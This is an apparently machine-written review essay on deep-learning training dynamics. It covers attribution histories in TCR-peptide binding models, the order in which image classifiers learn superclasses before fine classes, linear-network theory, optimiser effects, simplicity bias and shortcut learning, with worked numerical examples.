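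During training, the hit rates of the alpha and beta loops rose and fell together when the MHC was an input (correlation 0.68), but not when it was left out (about 0.06). In the version with the MHC, a cluster involving both chains was also dominant for more than 50 epochs, which never happened in the version without it.

A correlation of 0.06 means the two hit rates were almost unrelated. If the chains had conflicted throughout, with one improving as the other got worse, the correlation would have been clearly negative. Li and colleagues report opposing movements early in training, which is better evidence of a conflict. The correlation of 0.68 could partly reflect a shared trend, because any two curves that rise over 300 epochs are correlated. Correlating the changes between checkpoints instead would reduce this problem.

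### How a flat history becomes an event

The thresholds in EFT depend on each feature's own history, so they can make noise look like a stage of learning. In this invented example, residue A becomes important in the middle of training, and residue B never does. Each residue has its own cluster and counts as active at the two checkpoints where its score is highest.

| Checkpoint | Score of A | Score of B | Active residue | Dominant cluster |
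|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Neither | Neither |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | B | B |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.11 | A | A |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 | A | A |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.13 | B | B |

B's scores range only from 0.10 to 0.13, but B still has to count as active at some checkpoint. If the minimum for dominance is 0.10, B even dominates at checkpoints 2 and 5, where A scores higher. Step 4 ignores A at those checkpoints because A's score is below its own peak. A higher minimum would prevent B from dominating, but not from being active.

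Real clusters contain many residues, so a few are likely to be active at most checkpoints. The average then includes only the residues near their own peaks, so it exaggerates the importance of the whole cluster. The rule for merging clusters that are never active doesn't help, because every cluster with a score above zero reaches its own peak at some checkpoint and counts as active there, unless the required fraction is set at 100%.

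A simple control would be to shuffle the order of the checkpoints separately for each residue and run EFT again. This keeps every score but removes any timing the residues share. If the shuffled data produce similar active and dominant periods, the original periods are not evidence of stages in learning.

### Biologically plausible evidence

Agreement with known structures shows that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful, meaning that the model uses the highlighted residues. The middle of a receptor loop tends to lie closest to the peptide, so a map that always scored the middle highest could get a good hit rate without depending on the model. A useful baseline would score residues by position alone. The benchmark also omits receptor-peptide pairs that don't bind, which the classifier must recognise too.

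The models' performance is another reason for caution. The table shows each model's scores on its own test data and on two public challenges, IMMREP23 and IMMREP25. A score of about 0.5 is no better than guessing. The scores are best compared within a column.

| Model | Own test data | IMMREP23 | IMMREP25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetTCR-2.2 | 0.886 | 0.575 | 0.516 |
| MixTCRpred | 0.850 | 0.611 | 0.513 |
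| TULIP with MHC | 0.710 | 0.574 | 0.745 |
| TULIP without MHC | 0.736 | 0.587 | 0.744 |
| TCR-SRIM | 0.641 | 0.580 | 0.592 |

NetTCR-2.2 and MixTCRpred were close to chance on IMMREP25, which tests peptides the models have not seen. Their attribution histories may therefore show how they fitted their training data but little about how receptors bind. For TULIP, adding the MHC made the two chains' hit rates more consistent but did not improve the predictions, so the conflict between the chains was probably not what limited the model.

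Li and colleagues use the conflict to explain a recent finding that models do about as well without data on which alpha and beta chains are paired. The wider evidence is less clear, because according to the review *Machine Learning for TCR Repertoire Epitope Annotation and Pattern Discovery*, models that used paired chains generally did better in the IMMREP challenges than models that used only one chain.

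A model's attribution history also depends on the attribution method. MixTCRpred's history changed when Grad-CAM replaced AttnLRP, and TULIP's changed when AttnLRP replaced QCAI. This weakens Li and colleagues' conclusion that convolutional networks rely more on the peptide and transformers more on the receptor, because they studied only one convolutional network, and it was the only model they interpreted with Grad-CAM in the main comparison.

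Their solution is to use the most reliable method for each model. But if they judge reliability by agreement with known structures, they will select the most plausible history, which may not be the most faithful one.

The histories of NetTCR-2.2 and of TULIP without the MHC looked similar across three seeds, although Li and colleagues do not quantify the similarity. This makes it less likely that the patterns are accidents of a single run, but they could still be wrong, because an attribution method with a systematic bias would produce the same error with every seed.

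### Training a model towards the right contacts

The clearest changes came from TCR-SRIM, which can train with a penalty that pushes its contact maps towards known structures. Without this guidance, its hit rates fluctuated throughout training. When experimentally determined structures guided the training, the hit rates settled within about 70 epochs. The test structures were not used for guidance.

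Structures predicted by other AI systems also helped. Boltz-2 predicted the contacts between loops and peptides with the smallest error, but the alpha chain's hit rate was less stable with its structures than with AlphaFold3's. The alpha chain's hit rate was about 0.7 with TCRModel2's structures and about 0.5 with the experimental structures, even though the experimental structures define the right answer.

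Because the penalty directly rewards realistic contact maps, the improvement shows that TCR-SRIM can learn contacts and apply them to new complexes. It does not show that the model's predictions depend on the right contacts, although there is a stronger case for that than with the other models because TCR-SRIM's predictions pass through its contact maps.

Following Zhou and colleagues, a researcher could test EFT as a whole by planting a feature in the data. The researcher would assign random binding labels to pairs of receptors and peptides, then place a particular amino acid at one position in every pair labelled as binding. The cluster containing that position should become dominant as accuracy on new pairs rises. It should stay inactive in a control run where the amino acid is equally common under both labels. EFT would currently fail the control run, because its thresholds make every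 cluster active at some point.

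## Which classes does a network learn to separate first?

Researchers can study the order in which a classifier learned to separate its classes by looking only at its answers, without relying on an attribution map. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) did this with confusion matrices, placing similar classes next to each other so that confusions between them appeared as blocks along the diagonal. In several networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, two blocks contained more than 98% of the errors. One block held natural objects, such as animals and plants, and the other held artifacts, such as vehicles and devices. If errors fell on classes at random, two blocks of about this size would contain half of them.

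The same blocks appeared when the classes were ordered by WordNet, an English database that files each noun under more general ones, such as birds under vertebrates and vertebrates under organisms. The networks had never been given this hierarchy.

They then followed the matrix while training AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The main blocks were visible after one epoch, and smaller blocks appeared within them in the second. By the end of training, most confusions were between closely related classes.

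Alsallakh and colleagues also trained a version of AlexNet with extra branches that made its layers sort images into broad groups, starting with three groups at the first layer. Top-5 error, the share of images whose correct class is not among the network's top five predictions, fell from 19.6% to 13.02%. They attribute the whole improvement to the hierarchy, but they compared the new network only with standard AlexNet. An extra training signal in the lower layers might help even if the groups were arbitrary. They could have tested this by training the branches on random groups of the same sizes.

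### Correcting for lucky guesses

Measuring the order of learning also requires random groups, because a superclass is much easier to guess than a class. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, used WordNet to sort the ImageNet classes into three superclasses: 522 artifacts, 398 animals and 80 others, including plants and geological formations. Their networks trained only on the 1,000 classes. To score a network on superclasses, they replaced each predicted class with its superclass, so mistaking one breed of dog for another counted as correct.

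For comparison, they assigned the classes at random to three groups of the same sizes. A prediction lands in the right random group if the class is right, or if the class is wrong but happens to be in the same group. If p is the accuracy on classes, the expected accuracy on random groups is

p + (1 − p) × q, where q = 0.522² + 0.398² + 0.080² = 0.437

An untrained network therefore gets about 44% of the groups right. ResNet-18 finished with 69.8% accuracy on classes. At that accuracy, the formula gives 83.0% on random groups, which matches the measured figure.

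Malashin and colleagues track progress with two measures. Relative accuracy is the accuracy at an epoch divided by the best accuracy in the run. Relative gain first subtracts the accuracy of guessing, B, from both:

relative gain = (accuracy at this epoch − B) / (best accuracy − B)

The example below uses ResNet-18's final accuracies. The early accuracies on classes and real superclasses are invented, and the early accuracy on random groups is calculated from the formula.

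| | Early accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) | Relative accuracy | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 classes | 30.0 | 69.8 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 3 random groups | 60.6 | 83.0 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| 3 real superclasses | 88.0 | 96.3 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

By relative accuracy, the network seems to learn the random groups well before the classes, although nothing connects the members of a random group. Relative gain corrects this. Subtracting q from the formula leaves p × (1 − q), and the factor 1 − q cancels when one epoch's gain is divided by another's, so random groups always progress at the same rate as classes. Only the real superclasses are ahead of the classes. The errors at the early checkpoint also show this. Of every 100 answers, 70 are wrong, and 12 of those 70 (17%) cross from one superclass to another, compared with 56% if errors were random.

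### Six epochs or 64

Malashin and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet from random weights: two ResNets, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and a small convolutional network (MobileNet-V3). The table gives their final accuracies in per cent.

| | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | ViT-B/16 | MobileNet-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 classes | 79.0 | 69.8 | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| 3 random groups | 87.6 | 83.0 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
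| 3 real superclasses | 97.7 | 96.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |

In all four, relative accuracy rose much faster for real superclasses than for random groups. ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy on the three real superclasses after 6 of 200 epochs, but took 64 epochs on the random groups. The next table shows how many epochs it needed with other groupings.

| Images | Number of groups | Real superclasses | Random groups |
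|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 6 | 64 |
| All | 7 | 25 | 109 |
| All | 72 | 31 | 114 |
| Animals only | 2 | 6 | 46 |
| Animals only | 7 | 20 | 109 |
| Animals only | 18 | 48 | 114 |

The researchers had combined some WordNet categories by hand to make their sizes more equal. The 72 groups are a single level of WordNet with no merging, so the early lead of superclasses doesn't depend on the manual merging. Among the animals, the network learned to separate broad groups before narrow ones, as it would if it divided its classes step by step from the top of the hierarchy.

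The 95% threshold does make superclasses look more finished than they are. For ResNet-50, it corresponds to 92.8% accuracy on real superclasses, so the error rate is still 7.2%, about three times the final 2.3%. On random groups, the error rate at the threshold is only 1.4 times its final level. A plot of the remaining errors confirms that superclasses had proportionally more left to improve during the first 10 to 20 epochs, after which all three curves were similar.

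Superclass accuracy then kept rising slowly until the end of training. Increasing network size also reduced superclass errors proportionally more than class errors. ResNet-18 made 61% more superclass errors than ResNet-50, but only 44% more class errors. Networks make most of their progress on superclasses early, but they keep learning superclasses and classes together.

### Smaller groups and text

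The effect was weaker on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are grouped into 20 superclasses of five. Malashin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to 77% accuracy and found that real superclasses led random ones by a smaller margin, which was clearest on the training images. They note that small superclasses generally have less of an advantage, and that some in CIFAR-100, such as "vehicles 1" and "vehicles 2", are hard to tell apart even in principle.

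A preliminary experiment by Yamada, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex*, supports the same order with a different method. For each test image, they split the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits into a part that moves probability between superclasses and a part that moves it between classes of the same superclass. In a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, the within-superclass share rose from 0.68 to 0.74 over 200 epochs, so the remaining errors were increasingly between classes of the same superclass.

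This change is small, but it has a good control. Yamada and colleagues repeated the calculation for the trained network with 1,000 shuffled hierarchies, and the real hierarchy gave a clearly more uneven split. They report the unevenness as an entropy, which was 0.576 for the real hierarchy and 0.632 for the shuffled ones. An entropy of 0.632 corresponds to a within-superclass share of about 0.67, so the network began close to the level expected of an arbitrary hierarchy and moved away from it. In an untrained network, the real and shuffled hierarchies did not differ.

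Malashin and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to sort DBPedia encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, which they grouped into five superclasses. The final error was 0.67% on classes, 0.48% on random groups and 0.37% on real superclasses. The gap between real and random groups appeared in the early iterations. This is weaker evidence about the order of learning, because BERT had learned a lot about the meanings of words before fine-tuning. The superclasses also matched the errors less closely than in ImageNet. More than half of BERT's final errors confused classes from different superclasses, compared with about a ninth of ResNet-50's.

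Language models trained from scratch show a similar pattern with verbs. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) tracked how the probabilities of nouns after various verbs changed during training. Early on, the probability of a noun typical of a verb class, such as "airport" with verbs of motion, rose and fell in much the same way for every verb in the class. Differences between individual verbs developed later.

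### Distances between classes

Superclass accuracy depends on where someone draws the lines between groups. To avoid choosing a level of the hierarchy, Malashin and colleagues compared every pair of ImageNet classes directly. In WordNet, the distance between two classes is the number of links on the shortest path between them. In the network, they calculated it as follows:

1. Record a layer's features for a sample of images from each class, and use an algorithm called UMAP to compress them to ten numbers per image while keeping neighbouring images close together.
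2. For two classes, such as tabby cats and Persian cats, find the share of tabbies that have at least one Persian within a radius r.
3. Average this share over all radii from zero to a fixed maximum. The distance is 1 minus the average.

If the shares at three radii are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, the average is 0.6 and the distance is 0.4. For tabbies and trucks, shares of 0, 0 and 0.3 would give a distance of 0.9.

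The correlation between WordNet distance and feature distance rose steeply in the first five epochs of training ResNet-50. It peaked near 0.6 in the top layers about halfway through training, then declined. It was weaker in the lower layers throughout. At the peak, WordNet distance accounted for about 36% of the variation in feature distance, which is substantial given that the network was never given the WordNet hierarchy.

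The result depends partly on UMAP. With ordinary distances between the original features, the measure did not show classes moving apart during training, so the researchers used UMAP to compress the features first. Two simpler ways of calculating the distances gave similar correlations in the top layers, but both also used the compressed features.

### What happens to the hierarchy at the end

The late decline has a plausible explanation in neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found in three families of networks on seven image datasets. It develops when training continues after the network has classified almost every training image correctly. In the last layer before the output, four things happen:

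- The features of all training images in a class converge on their average, the class mean.
- The class means become equally far from the overall mean and equally far from each other.
- The output weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network's answer becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

For C classes, the cosine between any two class means, measured from the overall mean, approaches −1/(C − 1). Three classes end up 120 degrees apart, and 1,000 classes end up almost at right angles. In a fully collapsed network, the mean for tabby cats is as far from the mean for Persian cats as it is from the mean for trucks, so the distances between means no longer reflect any hierarchy among the classes.

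Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy on new images also improved during this phase. However, *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes several settings in which networks that collapsed more on their training images did worse on test images.

Malashin and colleagues checked whether superclasses collapse before classes do. They trained ResNet-152 for 350 epochs without augmentation, and it reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images but only 65% on the validation images. To apply the four measures to superclasses, they averaged the class means and the output weights within each superclass. Three of the four properties appeared earlier for the three superclasses than for the 1,000 classes. The fourth, equal spacing, did not develop for the superclasses.

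If the classes collapsed completely, superclasses of such different sizes could not be equally spaced. The individual class means would be equally spaced, and many of them averaged together largely cancel out, so the average for a large superclass would lie near the overall mean. With 1,000 classes, the average for the group of 80 would be about 3.5 times as far from the overall mean as the average for the group of 522.

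Complete collapse would spread each superclass over dozens or hundreds of separate points. The members of a superclass move closer together early in training, but they would have to move apart again to reach complete collapse. ResNet-152 did not reach it, since its class means still showed traces of the WordNet groups at the last epoch.

### Two explanations that failed

Networks may separate superclasses before finer classes because superclasses need only simple features from the lower layers, which tend to settle first in convolutional networks. Alsallakh and colleagues supported this view. They trained linear classifiers on the layers of AlexNet and concluded that early layers could separate broad groups almost as well as the output layer.

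Malashin and colleagues did the same with newer networks and got a different result. The table shows how accurately linear probes identified the three superclasses from each stage of the trained ResNet-18. A probe that always answered "artifact" would be right 52.2% of the time.

| Stage | Superclass accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 73.2 |
| Layer 2 | 79.6 |
| Layer 3 | 87.7 |
| Layer 4 | 95.5 |
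| Output | 95.8 |

The probe on layer 1 made more than six times as many errors as the one on the output. These probes were trained on only ten images per class. Probes trained on the whole training set did better, but their accuracy still rose from layer to layer. The same was true of ResNet-50 and the vision transformer, at both early and late checkpoints. AlexNet may have been different, but lower layers can't be the general explanation, because they carry only some of the information about superclasses and the network needs its upper layers for the rest.

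The other idea drew on some theories that networks learn the low frequencies in an image before the high ones. Low frequencies are the broad areas of light and dark that survive blurring, and high frequencies are fine details such as fur and edges. A blurred photograph may be enough to tell an animal from a truck but not one terrier from another.

To test whether the early network relied on low frequencies, Malashin and colleagues blurred the test images by different amounts and compared an early checkpoint with a late one (epochs 10 and 195 for ResNet-50, epochs 5 and 140 for the vision transformer). If it did, blurring should have hurt the early checkpoint's performance less than the late one's. They found no such tendency for either superclasses or classes.

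The test on ResNet-50 may have come too late in training to detect a brief reliance on low frequencies. The network had reached 95% of its best superclass accuracy by epoch 6, so a reliance confined to the first few epochs could have ended by epoch 10. Repeating the test on checkpoints from within the first epoch would show whether it occurred. Malashin and colleagues favour a different explanation, that features shared by many classes occur in more images and so get more training. Mathematical work on simplified networks makes this idea precise.

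### Confusions as a graph

All of these comparisons start from groups that people defined. Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026), in *The Confusion is Real*, present GRAPHIC, a method that can find the groups from the confusions themselves, in every layer and at many epochs:

1. At a checkpoint, train a linear classifier on the features from one layer. Its targets are the network's own predictions, not the true labels, so that its mistakes reflect the network's.
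2. Run the linear classifier on images it has not seen, and make a confusion matrix.
3. Delete the correct answers and treat the rest as a graph. Each class is a point, and an arrow from maple to oak has a weight equal to the share of maples that the classifier called oaks.
4. Divide the points into communities, so that as much weight as possible falls inside communities compared with a random graph in which each point has the same total weight coming in and going out.

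Fröhlich and colleagues applied this to ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and to a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. After one epoch, ResNet-50 was right only 3% of the time and gave a few answers far too often, mainly "computer keyboard", "sea" and "possum". When they changed the order of the training images but kept the same initial weights, "road" and "bear" replaced "sea" and "possum". Some of the earliest confusions therefore depend on the order of the training images.

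By epoch 26, at 55% accuracy, the graph had recognisable communities of people, trees, animals and objects, with many confusions between them. By the end of training, at 70% accuracy, the graph had more communities and fewer confusions between them.

They also measured how well the confusions matched groups chosen in advance, using a score called assortativity. Let E be a table of the average confusion from each group to each other group, scaled so that all its entries add up to 1. The score is

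r = (T − S) / (1 − S)

where T is the sum of the entries on the diagonal, which are confusions within a group, and S is the sum of all the squared entries. For two groups with 0.4 in each diagonal entry and 0.1 in each of the others, T is 0.80, S is 0.34 and r is 0.70.

The score for the division into natural and man-made things was already fairly high after one epoch and kept rising, which agrees with what Alsallakh and colleagues saw in AlexNet. The score for the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100 was much lower, although it rose with training and was higher in deeper layers. A division into six intuitive groups, such as land animals, humans and plants, scored almost as high as the division into two.

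As a control, Fröhlich and colleagues randomly assigned classes to two groups the same sizes as the natural and man-made groups. The score was about 0.3, which they interpret as weak group structure. But their formula gives about this value when there is no structure. If all four entries are 0.25, T is 0.5, S is 0.25 and r is 0.33. With M groups, evenly mixed confusions give 1/(M + 1), which is 0.14 for six groups and 0.05 for 20. The standard version of assortativity is 0 in all these cases. Relative to these baselines, the six intuitive groups match the confusions better than one would conclude from the raw score. Part of the gap between the official superclasses and the two-way division also comes from the formula.

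GRAPHIC also gives a reason to examine more than a transformer's last checkpoint, because a probe of the finished network would underestimate how well its early layers once separated the classes. As Fröhlich and colleagues' transformer trained, the accuracy of linear classifiers trained on the true labels rose and then fell in the early layers, while it kept rising in the later layers. The pattern recurred in versions with 4, 8 and 12 layers. Malashin and colleagues saw the same decline in their vision transformer, for superclasses as well as classes.

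### Similar in meaning or in appearance

Members of a superclass usually look alike, so networks may separate superclasses early because of appearance rather than meaning. When the two diverge, networks seem to group classes by appearance. CIFAR-100 divides mammals into several superclasses, partly by size, but the network's communities did not match these boundaries. In Tiny ImageNet, the transformer confused tabby cats with Egyptian cats but neither with Persian cats. "Tabby" is a coat pattern, not a breed, and many of the Egyptian cats in the dataset have it.

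Some confusions are between classes in distant parts of the hierarchy. In the second of ResNet-50's four layer groups, the linear classifier often mistook flatfish for men, but not the reverse. Many flatfish pictures show an angler holding up the catch. Alsallakh and colleagues found neurons in another network, GoogLeNet, that responded strongly to both wheeled vehicles and mammals, apparently because the two groups appear in similar poses.

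Fröhlich and colleagues edited pictures to test whether leaf colour affects how a network separates maples from oaks. Most maples in CIFAR-100 have red or yellow autumn leaves, while most oaks are green. When they recoloured three autumn maples green, the finished ResNet-50 no longer recognised any of them as maples and classified two as oaks. It had also mistaken a green maple for an oak, but classified it correctly when they gave it autumn colours. When they gave five oaks autumn colours, the network classified two as maples and assigned a higher maple probability to the other three. The sample is small, but because only the colour changed, the results are direct evidence that the network uses leaf colour to separate the two trees.

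Other classes may separate late, or never, because their labels are unclear even to people. ResNet-50 often confused the classes baby, boy, girl, man and woman. When 31 people labelled the same pictures, they made fewer mistakes, but they also confused boys, girls and babies. When they saw a picture again, they changed their answer 17% of the time.

Malashin and colleagues' main comparison can't distinguish meaning from appearance, because random groups control for the size of a superclass but not for how alike its members look. Handwritten digits have no superclasses in WordNet, yet Li and colleagues' network separated 7 from 2 before 7 from 1, which shares more strokes with 7. A more direct test would add groups of classes that look alike but are unrelated in meaning, such as animals and objects usually photographed against grass. If the network learned these groups as quickly as WordNet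 superclasses of the same size, resemblance would be enough to explain the order.

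## Why are some distinctions learned before others?

Networks trained on ImageNet learn to separate animals from artifacts long before they learn to separate one breed of dog from another, although "animal" is not one of the training labels. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explains a similar order in a network simple enough that its whole course of training can be calculated in advance.

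### A network with an exact solution

The network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as whether it can fly. It has two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, with no non-linear function between them, so its output for an input x is W₂W₁x. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual properties.

In this invented example, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Nine properties separate the animals from the plants, and two more separate the canary from the salmon. Each property is 1 for items that have it, −1 for items that lack it, and 0 for items to which it does not apply. A calculation called singular value decomposition splits the correlations between items and properties into modes. Each mode has a contrast among the items, a set of properties that follow this contrast, and a strength s. With suitably scaled inputs, the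 strength in this example is half the square root of the number of properties times the number of items:

- Animal or plant: s = ½√(9 × 4) = 3
- Canary or salmon: s = ½√(2 × 2) = 1

Let a be the amount of a mode that the network has learned so far. It starts at a small value a₀ and grows towards s. The mode has to pass through both layers, so a is the product of its strength in the first layer and its strength in the second. Gradient descent changes the strength in each layer at a rate proportional to the strength in the other layer and to the part of the mode still missing, s − a. If the two layers start out equal, this gives

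τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a unit of time equal to 1 / (number of examples × step size) epochs. Growth is slow at first because a is small, then speeds up, and slows again as a approaches s. Solving the equation gives the time to reach half strength:

t = (τ / 2s) × ln((s − a₀) / a₀)

For a₀ = 0.001, the animal–plant mode takes (τ/6) × ln 2,999, or 1.33τ. The canary–salmon mode takes (τ/2) × ln 999, or 3.45τ. With four items and a step size of 0.01, τ is 25 epochs, so these times are about 33 and 86 epochs. The table shows how much of each mode the network has learned at different times.

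| Time | Animal or plant (s = 3) | Canary or salmon (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| 1τ | 12% | 0.7% |
| 2τ | 98% | 5% |
| 3τ | 100% | 29% |
| 4τ | 100% | 75% |
| 5τ | 100% | 96% |

In a network with one layer of weights, both modes would reach half strength at about 0.69τ despite their difference in strength, because growth in one layer would not depend on growth in another. Larger initial weights also narrow the gap between the two times. With a₀ = 0.1, the formula gives 0.56τ and 1.10τ, a gap of 0.5τ instead of 2.1τ.

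Saxe and colleagues found that their network predicted for a while that salmon can fly. It had learned to tell animals from plants but not birds from fish, and one of the two animals in its training data flies. The prediction grew stronger at first, then weakened as the network learned to tell birds from fish. A prediction can therefore get worse across checkpoints before it gets better, even when the data are clean and the training is steady.

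The theory predicts that networks learn stronger contrasts first, whether or not they are broad. Saxe and colleagues proved that broader contrasts are stronger in data with a tree structure, where items inherit properties from common ancestors and occasionally lose or gain one. They also constructed data in which members of the same broad group differed so much from each other that the finer contrasts were stronger, so the network would learn those first.

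### What carries over to real classifiers

The derivation assumes linear units, squared loss, small initial weights, small steps and uncorrelated inputs. An ordinary image classifier has non-linear units, a different loss and inputs whose neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Its outputs are class labels instead of properties. If each class has its own output, the correlations between inputs and outputs are the average image of each class, weighted by how common the class is. A linear network would therefore first learn the strongest differences between average images, whether they come from meaning or from appearance.

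*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the theory to several kinds of non-linear network. A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. Near a saddle, training almost stops and the loss curve plateaus. The paper shows that every solution available to a narrow network also exists inside a wider one, typically as a saddle. A wide network can therefore pass through a series of solutions that need one unit, then two, then three, with a plateau at each. The units are neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads, depending on the network.

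The stages can arise in two ways. In linear networks, they come from differences in the modes' strengths, and making the strengths equal removes every plateau except the first. In a simplified attention network, they come from the random initial weights, because the unit that starts largest grows much faster than the others. Making the strengths equal shortens the plateaus in that network but does not remove them, so a sequence of stages does not prove that one pattern was stronger in the data than another.

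Zhang and colleagues worked out these dynamics only for two-layer networks, although their simulations of several deeper networks also showed stages. Large random initial weights usually prevent the stages. With intermediate initial weights, the plateaus fade, but the network still learns roughly from simple to complex. This case may be closer to ordinary training, where the loss often falls smoothly even though the network separates some classes before others.

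*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies how deep ReLU networks with small initial weights leave the saddle at zero. Along the best escape route, one direction dominates the weights of the deeper layers, and by layer 16 it is at least twice as strong as any other. This resembles the first stage of the linear theory, but it does not determine the order of the later stages. Barez and colleagues consider the link between these dynamics and the specialisation of attention heads unproven for realistic transformers.

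### An optimiser that changes the order

The order also depends on how the optimiser turns gradients into updates. Muon, an optimiser used to train the language model DeepSeek-V4, adjusts each update so that all its directions have about the same size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version in the two-layer linear network. In this version, all the modes grow at the same speed, so the weaker ones finish first. The time a mode takes is proportional to √s, so the canary–salmon mode would finish in 58% of the time the animal–plant mode needs.

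Dragutinović and colleagues then trained a convolutional network on MNIST digits with one bright pixel added to each image, in a different position for each digit. The network could use the shape of the digit, the pixel or both. To see which it relied on, they tested it on images where the pixel was in the position for a different digit. With ordinary gradient descent, the network relied on shape alone for longer and still relied more on shape at the end. With Muon, it began to use the pixel earlier and ended up relying on it more than on shape.

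On images without the pixel, gradient descent did better if the pixel had been faint in training, and Muon did better if it had been bright. The linear theory explains this if the shape is a stronger feature than the faint pixel but a weaker one than the bright pixel. Gradient descent concentrates on the stronger feature, while Muon learns both together.

Learning one thing at a time can also help a network find structure that several tasks share. In another experiment, a small linear network had to translate four numbers from seven input formats into seven output formats, but saw only 14 of the 49 combinations during training. Gradient descent found a common solution that also worked for the unseen combinations, but the simplified Muon fitted the training combinations perfectly and failed on the others.

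### Simple patterns or frequent ones?

Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn simple patterns before complex ones. Much of the early evidence came from comparing a network's answers with those of a linear classifier, as Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) did in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*. They measured how much the network's answers revealed about the correct labels, and what share of this information would be redundant to someone who already knew the linear classifier's answers. Comparing accuracy would not have been enough, because two classifiers can be equally accurate but right about different images.

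In one experiment, a network learned to tell the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When the network had just reached the accuracy of a linear classifier, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the information in the network's answers. A random classifier of equal accuracy would have accounted for 31%. As training continued, the network kept what it shared with the linear classifier and added more complex distinctions.

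In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), Refinetti and colleagues found that networks first use differences between the average image of each class, then covariances, and only later more complicated relations between pixels. A covariance describes how two pixels vary together. For instance, a stroke of a 7 might darken either of two pixels but rarely both, and the average image doesn't show this.

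Belrose and colleagues extended this finding to real data in 2024, according to *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying training dynamics. They found U-shaped loss curves on data that matched the real data only in its simpler statistics. The loss on such data falls while a network learns those statistics, then rises as the network starts to depend on more complex ones that the data lack. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) found the same progression in networks that generate images by removing noise, so it is not limited to classifiers.

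*Position* suggests that these results may instead arise because networks favour frequent patterns, which tend to be simple in natural data. Malashin and colleagues make a similar suggestion about superclasses, whose shared features occur in more images. The linear theory fits this view well. The animal–plant and canary–salmon modes are equally simple, since each is a single contrast, and the network learns the animal–plant mode first only because it is stronger.

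In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) compare a network to a program that compresses the training labels by storing a rule and the information needed to correct its mistakes. A more complex rule shortens the total only if it saves more bits in corrections than it adds in description. In an invented example, a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and gets about 10% of the labels wrong, so corrections add 0.47 bits per label. A complex rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. The simple rule gives the shorter total for up to about 1,900 labels, and the complex rule does beyond that. As the training set grew in the paper's experiments, networks switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor. This result concerns the amount of training data rather than the time spent training on it, so it does not directly predict how features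 change across checkpoints.

### How a shortcut starves the true feature

If a shortcut is easier to learn than the true feature, the network can learn the shortcut first, which can leave a smaller gradient for learning other features. Researchers call this gradient starvation.

Suppose a classifier must tell 7s from 1s in 100 training images, each with a red or blue mark in the corner. The colour indicates the correct digit in 90 images and the wrong one in the other 10. The top stroke, which is the true feature, always identifies the digit. With cross-entropy loss, each image pushes the classifier towards using the stroke in proportion to 1 minus its confidence in the correct label.

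At the start, confidence is 0.5 for every image, so the total push is 100 × 0.5 = 50. If the classifier then learns the best use of colour alone, its true-label confidence becomes 0.9 on the 90 matching images and 0.1 on the 10 exceptions. The push is now

90 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9 = 18

which is 36% of its original value. Half of this comes from the 10 exceptions. If λ is the share of images in which the shortcut agrees with the label, the push towards the true feature falls to 4λ(1 − λ) of its original value:

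| Shortcut agrees with the label | Remaining push |
|---|---|
| 60% | 96% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 4% |

A perfect shortcut, such as Dhayalkar's planted tokens in the texts that contained them, has no exceptions, so the push shrinks towards zero.

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) derived this factor and tested how the complexity of a shortcut affects learning. Their inputs were lists of numbers, each +1 or −1. In one task, the label was the product of ten of these numbers, and the shortcut was the product of four others, which matched the label in 90% of the examples. Such products are hard to learn because knowing all but one of the numbers doesn't help predict the result, and the difficulty rises steeply as more numbers are multiplied.

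A two-layer network with 100 neurons learned the shortcut before the true feature, although only the true feature predicted the label perfectly. Frequency cannot explain this order, because every example contained both features. This is good evidence that complexity itself affects the order of learning, at least for products of this kind.

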